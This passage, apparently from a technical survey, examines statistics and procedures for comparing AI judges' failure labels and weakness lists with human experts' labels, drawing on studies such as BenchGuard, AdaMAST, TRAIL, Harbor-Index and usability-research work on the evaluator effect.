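The choice of statistic can change the result greatly. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators label four sentences from news articles with any of 31 types of bias. They agree on 91% of the individual decisions. The chance-corrected coefficient closest to alpha is 0.23, while AC1 is 0.90. Removing the 20 types that nobody used cuts AC1 to 0.65 and leaves the other coefficient at 0.23. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the example shows that unused labels can raise AC1 substantially.

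A single figure for all the labels can also hide a serious weakness. Menzner and Leidner prove that the coefficient based on Hamming distance is a weighted average of the labels' separate coefficients. Each label has the weight 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of decisions in which labellers used it. Among the airline's 200 failed traces, a label used on 3 has about a fourteenth of the weight of a label used on 60. A model could miss every case in which the agent changed a booking without confirming who was asking, the expert's top concern, and the overall figure would barely change. A study should therefore report agreement for each label separately.

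### Severity ratings

Severity levels have an order, so a model that rates a "critical" weakness "high" is closer to the expert than one that rates it "minor". Ordinary kappa counts both as equally wrong. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is that number squared. Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures only whether two people put the cases in the same order.

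Suppose the airline's expert rates six weaknesses 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and the model rates each two levels higher, at 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but the two never give the same rating. The average gap is two levels, the same as if these ratings were paired at random, so linear weighted kappa is 0. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.25.

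Whether this matters depends on how the ratings are used. If engineers work down a list from the top, the model's order is just as useful as the expert's. If the airline has to fix everything rated 4 or above before launch, the model's ratings require four fixes and the expert's require none. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, covers both uses. It reports correlations for ranking AI systems, the average size of the judge's errors for detecting excessive strictness, and kappa for pass/fail decisions.

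High correlation often comes with good agreement, but not always. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models that scored answers as wrong, partly right or right. Of the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, 9 failed a further test based on kappa.

Lopsided data cause the same problem for weighted kappa as for ordinary kappa. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, found that weighted kappa could vary widely, and even fall below zero, when most cases had the same rating. When the counts were well spread, linear weighted kappa was 0.91 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.85. A test of severity ratings should therefore include weaknesses from across the whole scale.

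### The human ceiling

A model's agreement with an expert needs to be compared with the agreement between experts, called the *human ceiling*, measured on the same cases with the same statistic. For example, suppose a model and an expert reach a kappa of 0.60. If two experts working independently reach 0.85 on the same traces, the model is well behind, but if they reach 0.62, it does about as well as another expert would.

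Agreement between a model and experts must be measured the same way as agreement among the experts. Researchers often compare a model with the majority label of several experts, then compare the result with the agreement between individual experts. This makes the model look better, because the majority label is less variable than any one expert's labels. Han and colleagues avoid this by calculating kappa between the model and each of three human annotators separately, then averaging the results. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801.

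A model can exceed the ceiling by agreeing with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three experts each give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, while a model that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest average kappa in Han and colleagues' study, 0.813, which is a very small margin over 0.801. They call it and three other models "super-consistent", and say that this could reflect either better reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult cases.

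Many papers skip this comparison and instead describe kappa with a verbal grade. On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, kappa is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of American court decisions labelled by a language model, still uses the scale. It describes a kappa of 0.85 between people and the model as "almost perfect" and treats it as validation of the labels.

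Other papers set different thresholds. *LAMUS* cites minimums of 0.67 for language research and 0.70 for legal annotation. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses 0.60 as the standard for strong agreement but adds that many texts argue for 0.80. A kappa of 0.65 would meet the 0.60 standard but miss both minimums in *LAMUS*. The grades also don't account for how common the failures are or how precise the estimate is. In the airline example, the interval from 0.16 to 0.73 runs from "slight" to "substantial". Applying the grades to AC1, as some authors do, is worse because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data.

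### The alternative annotator test

After measuring the ceiling, a team still has to decide whether a model is close enough to it to do an expert's job. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 cases.

1. *Leave out one annotator.* Set one expert's labels aside and keep the others as the reference.
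2. *Compare.* For each case, calculate the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the absent expert. Count how often the model does at least as well as the expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. *Test the difference.* The model wins against that expert if a paired t-test shows that its rate is higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
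4. *Repeat and correct.* Do this for every expert, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which tightens the standard because several tests give more chances of a lucky win.
5. *Compute the winning rate.* Divide the number of wins by the number of experts. The model passes at 0.5 or above.

Suppose three experts and the model each assign one type of failure to the same 100 airline traces, with ε set at 0.2.

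| Expert left out | Model at least as good | Expert at least as good | p-value | Limit after correction | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |
| B | 81% | 90% | 0.021 | 0.018 | No |
| C | 80% | 90% | 0.034 | 0.027 | No |

With the correction, the model wins one of the three comparisons, so its winning rate is one third and it fails. All three p-values would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 without the correction, giving a winning rate of 1.

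A model can also win against an expert who matches the other experts better than it does. Expert A matched the other experts better than the model did on 15 traces, and the model did better than A on 10. The model still wins because the test allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points (ε = 0.2). With ε at 0.1, it would lose to A as well. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost all passed when it was above 0.3. Anyone using the test should set ε in advance and explain the choice.

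To compare models, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging the rates at which a model does at least as well as each expert. The average in this example is 82%. They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed, though some models passed only after seeing a few labelled examples. The results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape.

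Rare categories can distort this test too. In one of the ten sets, experts rated summaries and gave 89% of them the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B's scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, but it passed on consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a test on rare agent failures should use it. A model can also pass by outdoing annotators who were poor at the task, so studies should report how well the human annotators agreed with each other.

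### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs each person to label enough cases for a separate comparison, which is often impractical. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for instance, 288 annotators rated ten pairs of texts each, which left the test's winning rate uninformative. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that works when different people have labelled different cases. It replaces one human label on a panel with the model's and tests whether the panel agrees about as well as an all-human panel.

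Each case needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them. A program draws a random sample of the cases, with repeats allowed, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label per case with the model's to form a mixed panel, and calculates alpha again. The mixed panel's alpha may be lower by up to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the airline's experts have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.67. The program repeats the draw many times (300 in the published experiments) and recalculates the margin each time. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the draws.

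Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew which annotators were more accurate. With 200 cases, it accepted 98% of the models that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 cases, it accepted 88% of the better models. It also led to better decisions than the alternative annotator test on the same data.

They then tested 18 models on 20 sets of human labels for text, images, audio and video. In the main setting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best way of prompting each model raised that to 95. The dataset mattered more than the model, as every model passed on opinions in restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90. On one image dataset that also had independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups at least as accurate as the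 annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when the annotators are reliable (these were right 94% of the time), but none of the datasets involved diagnosing failed agents.

Passing the test means little when humans barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that, and most of these record people's preferences between AI outputs.

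A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in every demographic group. Similarly, if an airline's panel had six engineers and two support staff, a model that reproduced the engineers' view might pass while missing what the support staff had noticed.

The test also cannot detect errors that the model shares with the humans. Suppose the experts and the model all blame step 9 of the refund trace, where the agent misinformed the customer, and overlook step 4, where the agent opened the wrong fare rules. Replacing an expert's label with the model's would leave the panel in perfect agreement on the wrong step.

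## How do you compare two lists of weaknesses?

When the airline's expert and the model label the same traces from the same taxonomy, their labels can be compared trace by trace. Their overall lists of weaknesses are harder to compare because they use different words, and one entry on the model's list may cover half of an entry on the expert's. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the agent has in total either, which rules out Cohen's kappa because it requires a count of the cases that both labellers left unmarked. As Lewis and Sauro explain in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, two lists of discoveries can't supply that count because they omit any problem that neither person found.

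Researchers break both lists into comparable items, pair the items that describe the same weakness, and count the pairs. Their choices at each step can raise or lower the resulting score even when the model's findings stay the same.

### Turning two lists into pairs

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) compares lists of faults in AI benchmarks using a procedure that would also work for the airline.

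1. *Split entries into single issues.* Two concerns are separate if an engineer could fix one while the other remained. Suppose the model reports that the agent "reads the wrong fare rules and never mentions the refund deadline". Either problem could be fixed alone, so the entry becomes two issues.
2. *Merge entries that one fix would resolve.* The model also reports that the agent "tells customers refundable tickets are non-refundable". If this happens only because the agent reads the wrong fare rules, correcting the lookup removes both problems, and they count as one issue.
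3. *Pair the items.* Compare each expert issue with the findings about the same part of the system.
4. *Grade each pair.* Each is an exact match (the same root cause), a partial match (only the same area) or unrelated. "Refund answers are unreliable" would be a partial match for the wrong fare rules.
5. *Check the pairing.* If a language model graded the pairs, people should reread a sample, including pairs it called unrelated.

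The merging test depends on how broad a change can count as a fix. Sending every refund question to human staff would resolve all the refund entries, and withdrawing the agent would resolve the whole list. The test works best if "fix" means the smallest change that removes the fault.

Researchers who test websites have dealt with these choices for decades. In a usability test, evaluators watch people use a product and list the problems those people run into. For *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four evaluators watch 16 videos of people looking for flights on the United Airlines site. The evaluators wrote 119 entries. Removing repeats within each evaluator's list left 101, and merging entries across the lists left 61. The researchers then removed 23 suggestions and observations that weren't problems, leaving 38.

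That last step raised the average agreement between evaluators from about 36% to 41%. But the researchers chose the 23 entries from those that had matched nothing, so removing them could only raise agreement. It is safer to decide what counts as a weakness before pairing the lists. Sauro and colleagues also note that broad descriptions raise agreement, as broad labels do, so a study should report exact and partial matches separately.

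People also disagree about which items match. Hornbæk and Frøkjær, computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and match the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. The individual, team and expert matchings implied similar levels of agreement between evaluators, but they differed fundamentally on which problems were the same. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers gave 52 novices one set of problem descriptions and four matching techniques. One technique grouped problems with similar solutions, much like the one-fix test, and another grouped them by how the product's owner would prioritise them. The number of groups and their contents differed between techniques.

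Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a single correct matching exists. The one-fix test still makes sense for the airline because its engineers need a list of things to fix.

### Counting the overlap

Suppose the airline's experts list 20 issues, the model finds 30, and 12 of the model's findings each exactly match a different expert issue. The two lists then contain 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different issues.

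| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert issues recovered | 12/20 | 60% |
| Findings matched | 12/30 | 40% |
| Jaccard overlap | 12/38 | 0.32 |

The Jaccard overlap, used earlier for sets of labels, is applied here to whole lists. It is a useful single figure, but it doesn't show which list is longer. The two percentages show whether the model missed many expert issues or reported many things that the experts didn't.

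A model can raise its recovery rate by listing more findings. If it adds 30 speculative findings and 3 happen to match expert issues, its recovery rate rises to 75%, but the share of its findings that match falls to 25% and the Jaccard overlap falls to 0.23. A report of a recovery rate should therefore include the number of findings the model listed.

The experts may have overlooked some of the other 18 findings, so the share of findings that are real could be higher than 40%. All three measures treat every issue as equally important, so a study should name the issues that the experts found and the model missed.

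### BenchGuard's 383 findings

Tu and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on faults in benchmarks. A benchmark task for an agent usually has written instructions, a reference solution, an evaluation program and a software environment. The researchers' tool, BenchGuard, gives all four to a language model and prompts it to report any faults, with evidence, a severity level and a confidence score.

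The test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had reviewed these tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17 of them, changing the question, the answer or both. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. One task had three: an unspecified statistical correction, a gene wrongly classed as protein-coding and an incorrect reference answer. In 21 of the 24 issues, the instructions left out something an agent needed to know.

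Five models each audited all 50 tasks, and a language model graded their findings against the expert issues.

| Model | Findings | Findings matched at least partially | Expert issues matched exactly | Expert issues matched at least partially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 35 | 45.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 13 | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 24 | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 21 | 54.2% | 79.2% |
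| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 18 | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| All five together | 383 | 111 | 83.3% | 95.8% |

The best single model, Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 of the 24 issues. Between them, the five models exactly matched 20. The only issue that all five missed completely was an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". The whole audit cost less than \$15 and took under 12 minutes.

The five models together recovered 83.3% of the issues with 383 findings. Tu and colleagues didn't merge duplicates across models, so a fault that all five reported counts five times among the 383. Counting only issues that at least three models matched exactly would cut recovery to 45.8%, below the best single model. The gain from combining models comes from both their different strengths and the extra attempts. Running Opus 4.6 five times would help to separate these effects.

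The partial matches are less impressive than they look, because a long list of complaints about incomplete instructions will often match the general subject of an expert issue without identifying what is missing. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the longest list of findings and reached 95.8% on its own, the same as all five models together. Of its 114 findings, 78 were complaints about incomplete instructions, as were most expert issues.

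Gemini 3.0 Flash also graded the pairs, with instructions to choose "partial" when unsure whether a pair was partial or unrelated. To check its grades, Tu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 regrade the same 247 pairs. Agreement between the judges (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. The five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues by Flash's grades, 19 by GPT-5.4's and 17 by Sonnet's, so the headline result varied from 71% to 83% depending on the judge. The number of issues matched at least partially barely changed, at 23, 24 and 23 in the same order.

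The researchers also checked by hand every exact match counted in the 83.3% and found no errors. This is good evidence against false matches, but the check could not have found exact matches that Flash missed.

One BIXBench question asked for the difference between fungi and animals on a statistic about evolutionary trees. The experts added an instruction to report the answer as a decimal, not a percentage. Tu and colleagues consider this addition arguably unnecessary because the benchmark's judge already accepted both formats. BenchGuard got only a partial match on this issue, and an auditor that sensibly ignored the format would have received no credit.

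Another question asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups. The reference program dropped two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instructions didn't mention this step. All five models reported the omission as a serious fault, but the experts' revisions didn't correct it. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the program knew a good scientific reason for dropping the samples and so didn't notice that the instructions left out the step.

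The dropped samples count as an unmatched finding in the scoring, just like a false alarm. This is why Tu and colleagues use the term "human alignment rate" rather than precision. The experts' revisions don't list every fault, so they can't establish precision.

The published alignment rates also cover only the 17 revised tasks. On those tasks, 68% of Opus 4.6's findings at least partially matched an expert issue. Across all 50 tasks, the share drops to 32% (21 of 66), because findings on tasks the experts left unchanged have no expert issue to match. Anyone planning to review the findings also needs to know about the 45 that didn't match.

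Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched findings from the five models, which took them less than an hour:

- 112 were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm.
- 48 disputed scientific choices that were defensible.
- 44 asked for information that the test setup already supplied.
- 44 requested minor clarifications.
- 24 pointed to strong possible contradictions between parts of a task.

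The last 24 involve five distinct problems, including the dropped samples. In another, the question was about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seemed to be for a zebra finch. The researchers checked all five by hand but still call them possible faults because nobody outside the team had confirmed them.

The recovery rate on BIXBench is informative only because the experts were independent of BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues also ran the five models on ScienceAgentBench, where the models together exactly matched 11 of 12 faults that the benchmark's authors had confirmed. The confirmation shows that these faults are real. But BenchGuard audits had already found all 12, so, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, matching 11 of them provides very little evidence about how many other faults BenchGuard misses.

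### How much experts' own lists overlap

BenchGuard's 83.3% can't be compared with a rate of agreement between human experts, because the 24 issues come from a single set of expert revisions. A second panel might have produced quite a different list. When people examine the same product with the same method but report different problems, usability researchers call it the *evaluator effect*. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

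The usual measure is *any-two agreement*, the average Jaccard overlap across all pairs of evaluators. In the United Airlines study, one evaluator reported 14 of the final issues and another reported 17, with 10 in common. Their agreement was 10/(14 + 17 − 10), or 48%. That was the highest of the six pairs, and the lowest was 25%.

Any-two agreement in Hertzum and Jacobsen's review ranged from 5% to 65%. Sauro collected 33 results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median of 27%. When the evaluators had all watched the same sessions, the median was 59%, though two more results later brought the average for such studies down to 48%. Some of the variation probably comes from how problems were matched, since only one study in the collection defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

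These figures make the airline model's 60% recovery look better. If two experts each list 20 issues and share 13, their any-two agreement is 48%, and each recovers only 65% of the other's list. The model's recovery would then be close to a second expert's.

Experts don't reliably agree on the most serious problems either. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions. They found 93 problems in total, of which 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe of the 93, and no problem appeared on all four lists.

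Experts may not notice how much they disagree. For *Usability inspections by groups of specialists* (2002), Hertzum, Jacobsen and Molich asked 11 specialists to inspect a website alone and then combine their findings in groups. Two specialists' lists overlapped by only 9% on average, but the specialists felt they largely agreed. They saw their different observations as evidence for the same underlying issues, and the group work made them more confident in their own inspections. If an airline asked its panel members whether they had all found the same things, they could sincerely say yes even if their lists had little in common.

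MeasuringU, a company that studies how people use software, compared AI and human lists directly. Four of its researchers watched a six-minute video of someone trying to book a sushi restaurant in Denver on the reservation site OpenTable. ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each analysed the same video four times.

| Lists compared | Average any-two agreement |
|---|---|
| Two researchers | 66% |
| Two Gemini runs | 57% |
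| A researcher and a Gemini run | 36% |
| Two ChatGPT runs | 31% |
| A researcher and a ChatGPT run | 19% |

Both models agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with each other. ChatGPT was also inconsistent, and one of its runs shared no problems with any researcher. Pooling the runs improved the match. Of the nine problems the researchers found, ChatGPT found five in at least one run, Gemini found four, and the two models together found six. But the comparison covered only one video, and the most senior of the four researchers decided which of the human entries matched.

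The two models also reported 11 problems that no researcher had listed. According to Scott, in *AI Found One Real Bug*, MeasuringU later checked these against the video and judged that only one was real. Seven were false alarms, and three described events that never happened. In the real one, the participant used the browser's search function to look for "sushi" on a page that didn't list it. In one of the invented ones, Gemini reported that she had chosen the highest price tier, when she had chosen a middle one.

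### Estimating what both lists missed

You can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate roughly how many weaknesses both readers missed. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If 40% of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the population.

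*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how software engineers use the same reasoning to decide whether software needs another inspection. Engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

In the airline example, the experts found 12 of the model's 30 issues, or 40%. If they found 40% of all the weaknesses, their 20 issues imply a total of 50:

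estimated total = (20 × 30) / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different issues, so the experts and the model both missed an estimated 12. Even if the method's assumptions held perfectly, the estimated total of 50 would have a margin of error of about 12 in either direction due to chance.

The main assumption is that one reader finding an issue doesn't make the other reader more likely to have found it. This fails if some weaknesses are easier to spot than others. Suppose the agent has 64 weaknesses, of which 16 are easy to spot and 48 are hard.

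| | Total | Experts find | Model finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard | 48 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| All | 64 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

The totals for the two lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50. But 26 weaknesses remain unseen, more than twice as many as the method implies. The easy issues inflate the overlap, so both readers look more thorough than they are on the hard ones. BenchGuard's results show how much issues can vary in difficulty. At least three of the five models exactly matched 11 of the 24 expert issues, while none exactly matched 4 others. An estimate of 50 is therefore best treated as a likely minimum, provided the findings are real and correctly matched.

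Looser matching lowers the estimated total. If the airline counted three partial matches as shared issues, the overlap would rise to 15 and the estimate would fall to 40. False findings raise the estimate. In MeasuringU's study, the researchers listed 9 problems and the models listed 17, with 6 in common, which gives an estimate of about 26. Removing the models' ten mistaken findings cuts their list to 7 problems and the estimate to 10.5.

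## How well do models' failure labels match experts' labels?

Several studies have compared models' and experts' labels for the same failed runs. Models' labels often come fairly close to experts' on the broad type of failure, but agreement can fall by half when models have to name the exact type.

### Taxonomies written by people and by models

Much of this work starts from two taxonomies published in 2025, MAST and TRAIL. MAST, derived from hundreds of annotated traces, lists 14 recurring failures in multi-agent systems, covering faults in system design, breakdowns between agents and failures to verify results. TRAIL includes 117 traces of agents attempting tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Four software-engineering experts labelled these traces using 20 hand-written categories.

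A list of failures written in advance can't cover every failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a science agent whose derivation is numerically consistent but violates a physical law. The paper's program, AdaMAST, builds a taxonomy for each system from that system's traces.

1. *Analysis.* Language models read the traces and note the subject of the tasks, the agents' roles and any recurring behaviour.
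2. *Curation.* They propose labels of three kinds, depending on the remedy. System-level failures call for repairs to the software around the agents, role-specific failures for changes to one agent's role, and domain-specific failures for more knowledge of the task.
3. *Consolidation.* The program removes duplicates and any labels that the traces don't support.
4. *Agreement.* Four language models test the draft on five traces set aside for the purpose. They look for errors independently, keep those that at least two of them found, then assign labels and discuss them. The program accepts the taxonomy if the models' average kappa on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and the labels cover enough of the errors. Otherwise it merges, adds or redefines labels and tries again, for up to five rounds.

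Cemri and colleagues ran AdaMAST on tasks from six domains, and the resulting taxonomies overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.14 between pairs.

No person labels a trace at any stage. Cemri and colleagues say passing the final step shows that models can apply the taxonomy consistently, not that the labels are correct.

The final step is also easier to pass than a kappa of 0.75 suggests. The models confer and build shared rules for difficult cases, so their labels aren't independent. An error that only one model flagged drops out before the program measures agreement. If that error was the real problem, the taxonomy can pass without a label for it.

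### Broad areas and exact labels

To check whether the models' labels were correct, Cemri and colleagues compared them with TRAIL's expert labels. A panel of four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the 117 traces. The two taxonomies use different labels, so the researchers grouped both sets into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system.

The panel's kappa with the experts was 0.516 when it used TRAIL's hand-made taxonomy and 0.682 when it used the AdaMAST taxonomy with the same instructions. It was 0.725 under the full protocol, which also required the models to quote evidence for each label and discuss their choices.

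Surprisingly, the panel did worse with the taxonomy the experts had used. One possible reason is that AdaMAST's 29 labels are more specific. Six of them correspond to a single TRAIL category, "incorrect problem identification". Specific descriptions may help a model detect a problem, but a longer list gives it more chances to mark the right area for the wrong reason.

The result also depends on how many of the four models have to mark an area before it counts. The 0.682 requires only one model and the 0.725 requires two. The kappas for the AdaMAST taxonomy at each threshold show how much this matters:

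| Panel's procedure | One model is enough | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Quoted evidence and discussion | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The same independent labels can therefore produce a kappa of 0.68 or 0.31. The rise from 0.682 to 0.725 also understates how much quoting evidence and discussing the labels helped, because the second figure was calculated with a stricter threshold.

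Exact labels matched much less well, with a kappa of only about 0.34 between the panel and the experts on TRAIL's 20 categories. Some of the mismatch may come from translating one set of labels into the other, though 28 of AdaMAST's 29 labels had a clear counterpart in TRAIL. Cemri and colleagues note that TRAIL's developers also found exact labelling difficult. But they don't report how well the four experts agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

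The difference matters for fixing the agent. If a panel labelled a trace "reasoning error", the airline's engineers still wouldn't know whether to look at the fare rules or the refund calculation.

### Models agree with each other more than with experts

On TRAIL's 20 categories, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59 to 0.79, but none scored above 0.34 against the experts. On the three broad areas, the models scored 0.67 to 0.81 with each other and 0.54 to 0.74 with the experts. The models had discussed their labels, which probably raised their agreement. A developer who saw only the agreement between models would conclude that the category labels were almost as trustworthy as the area labels.

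Using models from different companies didn't clearly solve this. When one model's mark was enough, replacing the independent panel with four copies of GPT-5.4 lowered agreement with the experts (kappa) from 0.682 to 0.625. When two models had to agree, the same change raised it from 0.500 to 0.630.

Models can also agree with each other about whether a test is sound when human reviewers disagree with them. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of difficult tasks for agents. Gemini 3 Flash screened 1,311 candidate tasks for flaws, such as tests that check for something the instructions never mention, and narrowed them down to 307. On 74 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 also screened, the two models' decisions had a kappa of 0.75. But when 14 human reviewers applied the same criteria to the 307 tasks, they kept only a little over 110.

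### Models against the human ceiling

Four studies measured agreement between people as well as agreement with a machine. The first comes from the same Harbor-Index project. Shi and colleagues had two panels of three annotators label 182 failed runs from a wide range of benchmarks, and then had a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge label the same runs. (The paper's main text gives 200 runs and two annotators, but its detailed account of the method gives these figures.)

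In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs of agents carrying out scientific projects from first hypothesis to final report. The runs averaged 92 steps each. Three experts developed a taxonomy of 45 failure patterns with four root causes. The researchers tested their judge on 50 of the runs.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents each saw half of a puzzle and had to solve it by talking. Four experts and a judge answered four yes-or-no questions about 100 of these conversations:

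- Did every claim come from information one of the agents had?
- Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact?
- Did they combine their information before making the decisive claim?
- Did the agent receiving the answer work it out again before they finished?

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tested fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, for assigning causes to wrong answers. The rules inferred each cause from a few measurements. The answers came from question-answering models that had to cite supporting passages, not from agents.

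| Study | Cases | Experts or annotators | Labels | Kappa between people | Kappa between machine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 117 traces | 4 | 3 broad areas | not given | 0.725 |
| Cemri and colleagues | 117 traces | 4 | 20 categories | not given | about 0.34 |
| Shi and colleagues | 182 failed runs | 2 panels of 3 | 18 for people, 12 for the judge | 0.66 | 0.51 |
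| Fei and colleagues | 50 runs | 3 | 45 patterns | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 runs | 3 | 4 root causes | not given | 0.83 |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 conversations | 4 | 4 yes-or-no questions | 0.40–0.69 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Xia | 300 wrong answers | 2 | 6 categories | 0.588 | 0.355 (rules) |

These kappas can't be used to rank the judges, because kappa depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is, and the researchers chose their cases differently. Sun and colleagues picked equal numbers of successes and failures, while Shi and colleagues used only failures. Both the judge and the people scored higher in Fei and colleagues' study than in Shi and colleagues'. Comparing the last two columns within a row makes more sense, but it also needs care.

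In Harbor-Index, the judge scored 0.51, well below the 0.66 between the two panels, even though the test favoured the judge in two ways. Shi and colleagues revised the label definitions over 14 rounds, using the same 182 runs that produced the final score. They had also dropped six labels because the panels' kappa on them was below 0.5, so the judge had to apply only the 12 more reliable labels, while the human figure covers all 18.

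The scoring also put the judge at a disadvantage, because a label counted as correct if any annotator on either panel had chosen it, while the judge could choose at most three labels per run. A test on new runs, with the same 12 labels for everyone, would measure the gap more accurately.

The judge reached a kappa of at least 0.5 on six labels, with an average of 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the panels. Shi and colleagues describe this as human-level quality, but the judge's average was lower than the panels' even on these six labels, which were selected because it had done well on them.

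**AutoResearch.** Fei and colleagues' judge is an agent that can open a run's files and execute its code. Its labels agreed with the experts' labels on the 45 patterns with a kappa of 0.75. Claude Opus 5, which read only the transcript and answered in a single call, scored 0.53. The agent judge found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 64% for the single-call judge.

Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the files. This is plausible because some failures are visible only when someone compares the final report with the code. However, the agent judge also had a detailed checklist, nine rules drawn from earlier annotation, and a program that sent back weak analyses, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the files alone.

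The three experts reached the human ceiling of 0.85 in the fifth round of labelling, after repeatedly clarifying, merging and adding categories. The figure therefore measures agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together. Experts who had only read the definitions might agree much less.

**Collaboration.** The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.40 on whether every claim had a source, but the judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.71. This doesn't mean the judge was better than the experts, because a majority label varies less than any one expert's, as Sun and colleagues also point out. The judge's kappa was lowest (0.51) on whether the second agent had worked out the answer again, compared with 0.57 among the experts.

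Xia's rules always give the same label to the same measurements, but the labels were often wrong. The label depends on how well the passages a model cited match the passages it needed, and on whether its answer is correct. If the citations are mostly right but the answer is wrong, the rules can label the case an integration failure, meaning that the model failed to combine the evidence.

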